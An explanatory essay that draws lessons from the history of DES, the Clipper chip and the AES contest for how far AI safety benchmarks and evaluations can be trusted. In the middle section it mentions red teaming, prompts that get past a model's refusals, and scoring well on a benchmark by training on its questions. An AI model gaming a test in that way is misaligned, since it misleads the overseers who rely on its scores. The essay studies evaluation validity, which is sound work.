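# What the history of cryptographic standards teaches about trustworthy AI safety benchmarks

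## Why encryption standards and AI safety tests need trust

Cryptographic standards are public specifications for the mathematical procedures that keep data secret and show who sent it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, until 1988 the National Bureau of Standards) has issued the best-known ones since 1977, and banks, phone makers and governments in many countries rely on them. AI safety evaluations, which are much newer, are structured tests of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully. AI companies, government institutes and outside groups run them.

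Most people who depend on encryption standards or AI safety tests cannot check the results themselves. A bank cannot work out whether an encryption method is sound, and a health ministry cannot work out whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison. They have to judge the people who did the checking and their methods. Cryptographers have faced this problem for about fifty years, and AI safety testers can learn from some of what went wrong.

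### Ciphers, keys and two agencies

A cipher is a public procedure that scrambles data using a secret number called the key. The output looks like noise, but a recipient with the same key can run the procedure backwards to recover the message. The most common cipher of this kind is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST chose through an open contest. In public-key encryption, the scrambling and unscrambling keys differ, so a recipient can publish the first and keep the second secret. Digital signatures use similar mathematics to show that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Hash functions, which need no key, reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint.

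Anyone who guesses the key can read the message, so an encryption scheme needs more possible keys than an attacker could try. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022), a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need 10.8 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks faster than trying every key. An attack counts as a break if it shows that a scheme is weaker than its designers claimed, even if the attack is far too slow to use.

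A standard specifies one such scheme in exact detail so that machines from different makers can communicate. NIST (2016) explains that federal agencies must use its main standards for everything except national security systems, and that everyone else is free to ignore them. In practice, few ignore them. The financial industry adopted NIST's first cipher in 1981, and the common rules for wireless networks and secure web connections both specify AES.

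The other agency in this history, the National Security Agency (NSA), has two jobs. Its *Mission & Combat Support* page lists foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting and reading other countries' communications, and cybersecurity for the United States and its allies. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA. Technical staff from the two agencies meet every month, and the NSA may submit algorithms for NIST to consider. NIST has good reasons to work with the NSA, which has a great deal of expertise and has itself approved some of NIST's standards for Top Secret information. But an agency that reads foreign communications also gains when foreigners rely on a cipher with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only the agency can exploit. NIST acknowledges "the possibility for tension" between its own mission and the national security missions of other agencies. An outsider who knows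 that the NSA contributed to a standard cannot tell from the document which of its two jobs the NSA was doing.

### Why nobody can simply measure security

Testers can time how fast a cipher runs, but they have no comparably direct way to measure its security. In its *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, which named the winner of the AES contest, NIST justified the length of the process by stating that "there is no simple way to determine if an algorithm is secure".

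Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one working attack is enough to show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A year without a reported attack shows only that certain people, using the methods they had, did not report one.

Mathematical proof helps less than a newcomer might expect. Designers often prove that breaking their scheme would be as hard as solving some well-studied problem. Nobody has proved that the problems themselves are hard, and the National Academies point out that such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous questions in computer science. (There is one prominent exception, the one-time pad. It is provably secure, but its keys are so awkward to make and hand out that it is close to useless in practice.)

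Cryptographers state the strength of a cipher as the running time of the best known attack, so the figure can drop suddenly when someone finds a better one. HAWK, a signature scheme entered in a NIST contest, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a better attack in about 60 hours. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering the key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million, although the scheme itself had not changed. Another researcher at the company had the same model study AES. It found a faster attack on a reduced version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, but nothing that threatens the full cipher.

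Nobody had deployed HAWK. But in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself can't break, and Charles Babbage had noticed the same overconfidence in 1864. A designer's failure to find a flaw in his own algorithm is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure, while the strength of the evidence from an outsider's failure depends on the outsider's skill.

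How reassuring it is that reviewers found no attack depends on how likely they were to find and report one. Suppose a new cipher has a 50% chance of hiding a serious flaw. If its reviewers would catch such a flaw 90% of the time and they report nothing, the chance that a flaw exists drops to about 9%. If they would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance drops only to about 47%. The public sees the same result in both cases. A reviewer who finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it is no more use to everyone else than one who never looked. Outsiders therefore need to know who looked, for how long, and whether any of them had a reason to stay silent.

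### Kerckhoffs's principle

Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a design only if they can see it. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher that meets this rule can be published safely.

Suppose a company uses the same cipher machine in two hundred offices, and a thief steals one. If the company's security depends on keeping the key secret, head office can send out a new key and the offices can keep using their machines. If it depends on keeping the machine's design secret, the company has to replace all two hundred machines with a new design, which nobody outside the company has tested either.

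Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a good design may well slow an attacker down. They object to relying on secrecy because it breeds false confidence and because, over decades of experience, it has tended to make designs worse. Friendly researchers cannot report flaws in a design they have never seen. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a standards body can publish a cipher in full and invite anyone to attack it without harming the people who use it. Test questions for AI models cannot be published as safely, because a question on the open web tends to end up in some later model's training data.

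### Benchmarks and wider evaluations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes US encryption standards, now also houses the government's centre for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, spelled CAISSI on NIST's recent pages).

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester gives every model the same prompts, marks each answer, usually as a pass or a fail, and reports a figure such as the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests the model declined). One example is DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as an aid for government agencies judging how risky a model is in chemistry.

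Evaluation is the wider term. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several methods beyond question sets. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and works through a long task, such as finding a file hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and safeguards. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring whether the model makes a would-be attacker more capable, which is what people worry about. In November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on a draft document about uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI is short for superintelligence.

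Herley's asymmetry also applies to AI safety tests. One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but a clean score shows only that the prompts tested did not produce any on that occasion. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their makers had defined in advance. They complain that benchmark reports equate resistance to specific prompts with general safety.

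Yu and colleagues give an example in which similar refusal rates lead to quite different estimates of how often harmful exchanges occur. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content. They then multiplied the share of prompts that the model did not refuse by how often such requests turn up in real conversations. They estimated about 1 harmful exchange in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hateful content. Neither estimate accounts for how bad the harm would be.

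Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. Users can get more out of a model than testers did, through better prompts, extra training or added software. The AI Security Institute admits that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. When it wrote, it considered the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

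### Two things to attack

In cryptography, experts attack the same cipher that users rely on. In AI testing, the cipher has two possible counterparts, the model under test and the benchmark. Experts can attack the model's safety or the benchmark's validity, meaning whether its score measures what its makers claim.

| | Cipher compared with the model | Cipher compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
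| A successful attack | A prompt that gets past the model's refusals | A way to score well without being safe, such as training on the test questions |
| Who could hide a weakness | The model's developer | The author or sponsor of the test |
| Question it suits | Have skilled people tried hard enough to make this model misbehave? | Who chose these tasks and this scoring rule, and did they give their reasons? |

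Comparing the cipher with the model works best for questions about effort, such as how many attackers tried to break it, how skilled they were, how long they spent and what access they had. Comparing the cipher with the benchmark works better for questions about origin and motive. This second comparison will probably be more useful here, because the bitterest disputes over NIST's standards were about who had written them and why. Both comparisons fail in places, most obviously because a published cipher stays the same while companies keep changing their models.

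The two comparisons are easy to confuse, but an unsafe model and an invalid test have different consequences. If the test is valid, an unsafe model gets a bad score and people find out, but an invalid test may give the same model an excellent score, and then hardly anyone has a reason to look again.

### Who has to believe the result

AI companies submit their models to these tests and may lose money because of the results. A company has reason to fear a test that a competitor paid for, helped to write or saw in advance. A careless tester could hurt it nearly as much. A scoring rule that counts ordinary chemistry tutoring as weapons advice might delay a product for no reason, and a tester with poor security might leak the details of an unreleased model.

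Foreign governments fear that the American tester is serving American interests, a fear that runs through the history of the NSA. It might go easy on US companies, or it might find a dangerous weakness and save it for US intelligence services. Recent news will not have reassured them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It did publish the draft on uplift later that month. The White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it had not released the text. A government that distrusts the tester of a cipher can have its own experts review the public design, but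 it needs the developer's permission to examine a closed AI model.

The public has a simpler fear, which is that companies may be marking their own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or assessors they select. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes also test models, though they depend on the companies for early access. A careless test can mislead the public without any dishonesty if newspapers report a pass on a narrow set of prompts as a finding that the model is safe. Hall and colleagues add that some technologies, such as banking and algorithmic decision-making, are so widespread that people can neither understand them nor opt out of them. People who have never heard of a benchmark may still have their loan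 applications processed by a model that passed it.

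## DES and the Clipper chip: standards whose reasoning was secret

NIST published its first cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in full, but nobody published the reasons for its design. IBM had designed the cipher with advice from the NSA and agreed not to disclose how it had chosen the most important parts. Outsiders spent most of two decades wondering whether the NSA had made DES stronger or weaker, and as far as anyone can now tell, it did some of both.

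### How IBM's design became a standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. Coppersmith was a mathematician on IBM's design team, so he is well informed about DES but not a neutral source.

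NIST wanted a cipher for unclassified government data. According to NIST's short official history, *Data Encryption Standard*, a public call in May 1973 drew nothing suitable, and a second in August 1974 drew IBM's design. NIST published the specification in March 1975, asked for comments, held two workshops in 1976 and issued the standard in 1977.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that NIST knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA. NIST therefore asked the NSA to help evaluate the algorithms submitted for DES, and found only IBM's acceptable.

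### What an S-box does

DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds. In each round, a scrambling function takes one half and part of the key, and the cipher combines the output with the other half by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

The core of the scrambling function is a set of eight small tables called S-boxes (short for substitution boxes). Each takes six bits and outputs four. The first and last of the six bits pick one of four rows, the middle four bits pick one of 16 columns, and the number in that cell, written in binary, is the output. In one of the S-boxes, the input 000000 gives 14, or 1110. If the fifth bit changes, making the input 000010, the same table gives 4, or 0100. Changing one input bit has changed two output bits, and over 16 rounds such changes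 spread through the whole block.

The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear. Coppersmith notes that DES would be trivial to break if they were linear too. An attacker could then write the whole cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. The strength of DES therefore depends on the 512 small numbers in the eight S-box tables, and a designer who wanted to weaken the cipher without anyone noticing would probably start with those numbers.

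### The argument over the S-boxes

In September 1976, 42 people from government, industry and universities met at what is now NIST to look for weaknesses in DES. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs said that the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random. Walter Tuchman, who had led the design at IBM, agreed and said that this made the cipher stronger.

He would not say how. He explained that when IBM sought approval to export the cipher, it discovered that some of the design principles were classified. The NSA had asked the company not to reveal those principles or the details of the attacks it had tried. IBM would say only that it had spent 17 man-years on analysis and found no shortcut.

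Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer and persistent critic of the standard, told the meeting that the NSA had "a vested interest in imposing a weak algorithm". John Scantlin's company, Lexar, planned to use DES to transfer large sums of money and had done its own study of the algorithm's tables, called S-boxes. "We feel we know how the algorithm works, but not why it works," he said. Lexar found that flipping every bit of both the message and the key flips every bit of the output, which can cut a search for the key roughly in half. It also found a good deal of odd structure in the S-boxes, but no attack that used it. A NIST official replied that it was wrong to assume impropriety without evidence, and asked anyone who knew of a fault in the S-boxes to name it.

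Neither side could make much more progress. The tables would show structure whether IBM had deliberately strengthened them or they contained a hidden weakness, so Lexar could conclude very little from finding structure.

Sloane wanted the S-boxes filled at random, which would have removed the suspicion but weakened the cipher. One of IBM's secret rules was that changing a single input bit must change at least two output bits. Each S-box has 192 pairs of inputs that differ in one bit, and random filling has about 5 chances in 16 of breaking the rule for any given pair, so practically no random S-box would pass.

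Branstad and colleagues report that most participants accepted Tuchman's explanation. The workshop favoured adopting DES while analysis of its strength continued. Hellman conceded that it was probably the best standard available at the time, though he still wanted the classified material released.

It remains slightly unclear how much the NSA contributed to the S-boxes. NIST says that the NSA recommended several changes and that IBM altered the S-boxes to improve security. Tuchman told the workshop that the published algorithm was exactly what IBM had submitted. Both accounts can be true if IBM made the changes before submitting the algorithm. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated claims that the NSA had sabotaged the cipher, and its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concludes that the agency "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and "did not tamper with the design of the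 algorithm in any way". The full study stayed classified, so the critics who had complained about secrecy could not read it.

### 48, 56 or 64 bits

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM" that a shorter key was enough. Outsiders could debate the key length far more productively than the S-boxes, because anyone could calculate the number of possible keys.

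A 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would try every key in about 20 hours and find the right one in half that time on average. Each extra bit doubles the work, so adding or removing eight bits changes it by a factor of 256.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all on this machine | The workshop's view |
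|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | Under 5 minutes | Too short for most applications |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 20 hours | Adequate for business at present |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 7 months | Better, but not worth the cost and delay |

People disagreed about whether anyone would build such a machine. Hellman thought it would cost $20 million. Tuchman thought it would cost ten times that and be delivered in 1981 at the earliest, and he did not believe anyone would try. An earlier NIST workshop on hardware had estimated $72 million and completion in 1990. Hellman pointed out that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years. On the other side, the chip maker Motorola had warned that making its chip 10% more complex would delay it by about two years. The workshop's consensus was to proceed with 56 bits, although some members vigorously opposed it.

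The critics were right that DES's key was too short, but they expected it to be broken sooner than it was. In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Smid (2021), who led NIST's work on the replacement for DES, describes how it happened. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers found a DES key in 96 days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two partners built a special machine called Deep Crack, which found one in 56 hours. NIST puts the machine's cost at about $130,000 and its average search time at about four and a half days. At that speed, an average search for a 64-bit key would have taken about three years.

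In fairness to those who defended the 56-bit key, most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted expected DES to be secure for at least five to ten years, and it lasted twenty before anyone publicly cracked it. Tuchman and NIST had also known from the start that users could run DES three times with different keys, which makes searching for the keys far too much work for a machine like Deep Crack. NIST recommended this triple version in 1999 and withdrew single DES in 2005.

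### The attack that IBM already knew

Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way to attack ciphers like DES. It finally let outsiders test the S-boxes.

An attacker can't trace a single message far through DES, because the cipher XORs unknown key bits into it before every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead tracks the difference between two messages. If the cipher XORs bits *a* and *b* from the two messages with the same key bits *k*, the difference between the results is still *a* XOR *b*, whatever *k* is.

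The S-box's output depends on the key, but some output differences are more common than others. When two inputs differ by 110100, for example, one of the DES S-boxes gives outputs that differ by 0010 in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. The attacker links such likely differences into a path through the cipher. He then gets the owner of the key to encrypt an enormous number of message pairs with the right starting difference. A pair whose encrypted versions differ as predicted gives him information about the key.

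In 1994 Coppersmith revealed that IBM's team had known this technique by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes to resist it. Under one of the rules he published, no output difference may occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs that share a given input difference. Other rules force a difference to spread to many S-boxes, each of which cuts the attacker's odds by at least a factor of four.

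The most promising path left runs through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. Its chance of getting through one of those rounds is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. IBM had chosen and arranged the S-boxes to keep that chance low. In the full attack, the path has to get through six such rounds, which happens about once in 234<sup>6</sup>, or 160 trillion, attempts. Biham and Shamir likewise estimated that the attack would need about 160 trillion messages.

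Differential cryptanalysis was never a practical threat to DES, because the owner of the key would have to encrypt more than a quadrillion bytes chosen by the attacker, in eight-byte messages. Trying all the keys takes more steps, but an attacker can do that on his own machines.

Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel rumours about his own team's work, so his account is not enough on its own. But Biham and Shamir had set out to break DES, and their result is good independent evidence that the S-boxes were strong.

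### What the secrecy protected

According to Coppersmith, IBM kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, the company accepted that revealing the technique would weaken the United States' lead in cryptography.

A Japanese cipher called FEAL supports his case. In 1988 a researcher used some of the same ideas to attack a four-round version, and in 1990 another researcher published an attack on its eight-round successor. The technique still worked on ciphers from capable designers elsewhere sixteen years after IBM knew of it, while DES had protected its users against it from the beginning. This could suggest that the secrecy did the public no harm beyond causing some worry.

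In 1977, the NSA confirmed that Lexar's study had worked out several of the secret rules, including the rule that changing one input bit must change at least two output bits. NIST published the NSA's comments in its workshop report that year, but more than ten years passed before any outsider published an attack of this kind. IBM could evidently have released part of its list without revealing the technique, though the rule that limited repeated output differences would have been a much stronger hint.

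The secrecy also kept the list of design rules from people who might have improved it. By 1994 Mitsuru Matsui had developed linear cryptanalysis, which exploits S-box outputs that come close to a linear formula. It needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose it. IBM had a rule against near-linear behaviour in single output bits but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, none for combinations of them. He thought the broader rule would have made DES more resistant to Matsui's attack. No one knows whether an outside reader in the 1970s would have spotted the gap.

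I think the secrecy protected a real advantage, but the critics' suspicion was reasonable. A critic who believed that the NSA had pushed for a shorter key had some reason to distrust the S-boxes too, and the NSA's silence would have looked the same whether it had strengthened them or weakened them. AI testers may have equally good reasons to keep their tasks or scoring rules secret. What could they publish that would let outsiders tell a strengthened test from a rigged one?

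### A cipher with a spare key

With the Clipper chip, the government kept the cipher itself secret. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use the device to escape wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a new system from the NSA, and in return agreed to buy many of the devices. The Clinton administration announced the system in April 1993. Companies that adopted it could freely export their products, while the law made it very hard to export other strong encryption.

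The Clipper chip ran SKIPJACK, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, inside tamper-resistant hardware. It also supported key escrow, in which someone other than the users holds a copy of the keys. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of it.

The two devices agreed on a new session key for every call. The receiving chip needed a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field before it could decrypt anything. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) lists the block's contents: the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted under that chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect changes. The sending chip encrypted the whole block with another key, which all the chips shared.

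Police with legal authority for a wiretap would record the call, unlock the access field with the common key and read the serial number. They would send that number to the two agencies, join the two halves of the permanent key, use that key to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

### Five experts inspect SKIPJACK

To reassure people about a secret cipher, NIST invited five experts from outside the government to examine its design and report publicly. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) concluded that there was "no significant risk" that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut. They had questioned the designer, heard from the head of the NSA's evaluation team, run statistical tests on one of the NSA's supercomputers and checked the cipher against differential cryptanalysis.

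The reviewers also considered an attacker who tries every key. SKIPJACK's key is 24 bits longer than DES's. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it will take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for this attack on SKIPJACK to cost what it did on DES in 1993.

The panel's verdict on the cipher held up. The NSA made SKIPJACK public in 1998, and Smid reports that people then considered it strong for its key length. By 2015 NIST had disallowed it for encryption because 80-bit keys no longer gave enough security.

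Yet Smid recalls that the report changed few minds. The experts finished about five weeks after their first meeting, and they admitted they had no time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own, or of the public work on DES. They concentrated instead on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. The report described a thorough process, but its assurance rested largely on the NSA's own account, which is likely why it did little to persuade readers who suspected the agency of planting a weakness.

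The choice of experts may not have helped public trust either. One worked for AT&T, which was selling the Clipper device, and another was Tuchman, who had defended the secrecy of the DES rules in 1976. Nothing suggests that either man slanted his findings, but a doubter had no way to check.

The report also left most of the critics' questions unanswered. According to Blaze, critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read, who would protect the database of keys from thieves, and why anyone would buy special chips when software was becoming fast enough. Manufacturers expected foreign customers to avoid products with key escrow. The panel had looked into parts of the wider system but put off its conclusions to a later report because the government was still designing some of those parts.

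### How Blaze forged the access field

The best-known flaw turned up in one of the parts that the panel had left for later. The NSA gave Blaze a prototype card with a chip from the Clipper family and agreed that he could publish what he found. He did not know how SKIPJACK worked and did not try to break it. He wanted to know how the card forced its users to send a genuine access field, and he found out by experimenting through its ordinary interface. The attack in Blaze goes as follows:

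1. The receiving chip decrypts nothing until it has an access field that passes its check.
2. The chip cannot verify the serial number or the encrypted session key, because it does not know the sender's permanent key. It can verify only the checksum.
3. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block passes about once in 65,536 tries.
4. The sender's own card can run the same check. The sender feeds it random blocks until one passes.
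5. The sender transmits that block. The receiving chip accepts it and decrypts the message as usual, but police who unlock the field find a meaningless serial number and a useless session key.

Each try took 38 milliseconds, so the average search took about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait at the start of a phone call but tolerable for email or stored files, and 60 cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. Blaze built a file storage program that used the trick. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the average search on one card to about five years. Two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps had an even easier method, in which the sender transmitted no access field and the receiver's chip generated its own.

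NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 1994) pointed out that the attack did not expose anyone's messages. It added that government researchers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, makes a similar defence in a passage reprinted in *A history of backdoors* (2015).

They are right that the encryption was as strong as before. But wiretap access was Clipper's main distinguishing feature, and the panel had cited protecting that access as a reason to keep SKIPJACK secret. Anyone who knew the cipher could build devices without a working access field. Blaze got much the same result using an NSA card, without knowing the cipher.

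Smid wonders whether a larger community of designers would have avoided the flaw, and there is some reason to think so. In January 1994, months before Blaze's paper became public, Ken Shirriff suggested in an online newsgroup that someone might forge the checksum by trial and error. Frankel and Yung describe their own attacks on Clipper and other escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

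Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his work, because the key database was too tempting a target and the chips made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four causes that other scholars have proposed: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, legal challenges, disagreements among lawmakers, and industry's fears for its growth abroad. By 2001 the government had almost entirely abandoned key escrow, and NIST had turned to an open contest to replace DES.

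Outside reviewers of AI models may face the same limits as the SKIPJACK panel when a developer decides what they see and how long they have. Who should choose their questions, and what would make their answers convincing to people who cannot see the evidence?

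## An open contest chooses AES and SHA-3

By 1996 NIST needed a replacement for DES, and after Clipper few outsiders would have trusted one that the US government had designed. Smid recalls that some people questioned whether NIST should be setting cryptographic standards at all. The agency had only a small group working on cryptography and no money for outside research. It decided to hold a contest in which anyone in the world could enter a cipher or attack the entries.

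### Criteria before candidates

NIST published draft requirements in January 1997 and received more than thirty sets of comments. In April, 73 people debated the draft at a workshop. They asked for 128-bit and 256-bit keys, and NIST's final call required both, plus 192-bit keys. Smid considers this very significant because key length had caused so much trouble with DES, and this time outsiders had chosen it openly.

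NIST called for entries in September. Each cipher had to encrypt 128 bits at a time, and its designers had to supply a full specification, working code, an estimate of its strength and their own analysis of how it stood up to known attacks. Security would count most, ahead of cost (licence fees, speed and memory) and qualities such as simplicity. NIST had no entries yet, so it could hardly have written these criteria to suit a favourite. According to Roback and Dworkin (1999), in *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference*, it announced them in advance partly to avoid any question of bias.

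Entrants also had to agree in writing that anyone could use their cipher without paying royalties if it won. Otherwise NIST would have been choosing which company could collect a fee from most of the world's banks and phone makers. But a losing entrant could still claim that the winner infringed one of its patents. *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference (AES2)* (Dworkin, 1999) reports that NIST asked all fifteen teams to waive such claims and that eight agreed without conditions. IBM appeared to waive its patent on its own entry but none of its other patents. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Foti, 2000), a NIST briefing on the selection, says that patents played no role in the choice.

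### Fifteen ciphers, one of them broken at once

NIST received twenty-one submissions by the June 1998 deadline, six of them incomplete. The other fifteen came from twelve countries, according to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001). The entrants included IBM, Deutsche Telekom, Japan's NTT, a French national research centre and a company in Costa Rica. Under US export law, NIST could send the written specifications anywhere, but it needed a licence to send the disk with the code outside the United States and Canada. People abroad eventually wrote their own code, which solved the problem.

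Few academics had come to the 1997 workshop, so NIST held its next three meetings alongside conferences that cryptographers already attended. About 200 people came to Ventura, California, in August 1998, 180 to Rome in March 1999 and 230 to New York in April 2000. The Rome participants came from at least 23 countries.

At Ventura each team presented its cipher and took questions. Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, was broken at the meeting. Berson (2020), in *The AES Project*, says that an audience member, Richard Schroeppel, broke it during the presentation. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's placed the break in the question session, and Roback and Dworkin write that several attendees mounted attacks afterwards. These accounts may describe different stages of the same afternoon's work.

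MAGENTA's 128-bit version split the key into two 64-bit halves and used them in a symmetrical order across its six rounds of scrambling, so decryption worked almost exactly like encryption. The attackers used that symmetry to find the key in about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> to try every key. The attack was impractical because it also required the encrypted versions of 2<sup>64</sup> messages chosen by the attackers, but it showed that the cipher was far weaker than one with a 128-bit key should be.

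### Rivals as reviewers

Four of the six people who wrote up the attack on MAGENTA had designed competing ciphers. Schroeppel had an entry too. Entrants attacked rival ciphers throughout the contest. Members of the team behind Twofish, an American entry, attacked FROG and SAFER+. Vincent Rijmen, co-designer of the Belgian entry Rijndael, attacked LOKI97 with Lars Knudsen, who had worked on two other entries. Entrants who broke a rival's cipher improved their own chances and got a paper to publish, so NIST had skilled reviewers with strong reasons to report what they found.

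By the end of the first round, researchers had reported major attacks on five of the fifteen ciphers. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999) say in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that NIST itself verified the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97. The five were also among the slowest entries, which made them easy to drop.

Rivalry was less helpful when people compared speeds. In Rome, Berson chaired a session of such comparisons and advised the audience to consider who had produced the data and what agenda they might have. Eli Biham, one of the designers of Serpent, then proposed timing each cipher with the fewest rounds he believed secure, plus a small fixed allowance. By this measure Serpent, which had a reputation for being slow, came second. Someone asked why he had used timings that seemed to favour his own cipher. Biham answered that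 they came from his own computer and invited others to repeat the comparison with different timings. Matt Robshaw of RSA Laboratories, which had entered RC6, presented a ranking based on NIST's timings, which put the usual favourites back on top. Everyone there had an interest in the outcome, but each team had competitors who would check its figures.

The NSA also had a conflict of interest, because it was advising NIST on the entries. Berson writes that some people at the agency badly wanted to compete, but its leaders decided against it. Smid saw no good outcome from an NSA entry, because a win might have led cryptographers to conclude that NIST had rigged the contest from the start, and a loss might have angered and embarrassed the agency.

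Some of the NSA's help was public. *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*, by Weeks, Bean and colleagues, describes the agency's simulations of how the finalists would perform on chips. A 2000 article in *Communications of the ACM* noted that people had mistrusted the contest at first, but that no one had complained about the NSA's part in the evaluation.

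If the NSA had told NIST about a classified weakness in one of the ciphers, NIST might have had to reject that cipher without explaining why. The two agencies discussed this problem and found no good solution, so NIST went ahead and hoped it would not arise. It never did, so the contest stayed open partly through luck.

### Five finalists and their security margins

NIST named five finalists in August 1999: MARS from IBM, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. They were also the five most popular ciphers in an informal poll at the Rome conference, though NIST did not treat the poll as binding. MAGENTA came last, with 1 vote in favour and 84 against.

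Nobody had an attack on the full version of any finalist, so the debate turned to security margins. Cryptanalysts usually start by attacking a version of a cipher with fewer rounds, and the security margin is the number of rounds the full cipher has beyond what it seems to need. A cipher that needs 10 rounds to resist every known attack and has 12 has a margin of two rounds, or 20%. Extra rounds slow the cipher down, but they protect its users if someone later improves the attacks.

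The table compares the margins with the votes. Respondents to the Rome poll said which ciphers should become finalists. The New York figures come from *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*, a post to a mathematics mailing list.

| Finalist | Rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin | Rome, for and against | New York, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael (128-bit key) | 7 of 10 | Adequate | 77–1 | 86–10 |
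| Serpent | 9 of 32 | High | 52–7 | 59–7 |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 | High | 64–3 | 31–21 |
| RC6 | 15 of 20 | Adequate | 79–6 | 23–37 |
| MARS | 21 of 32 | High | 58–6 | 13–84 |

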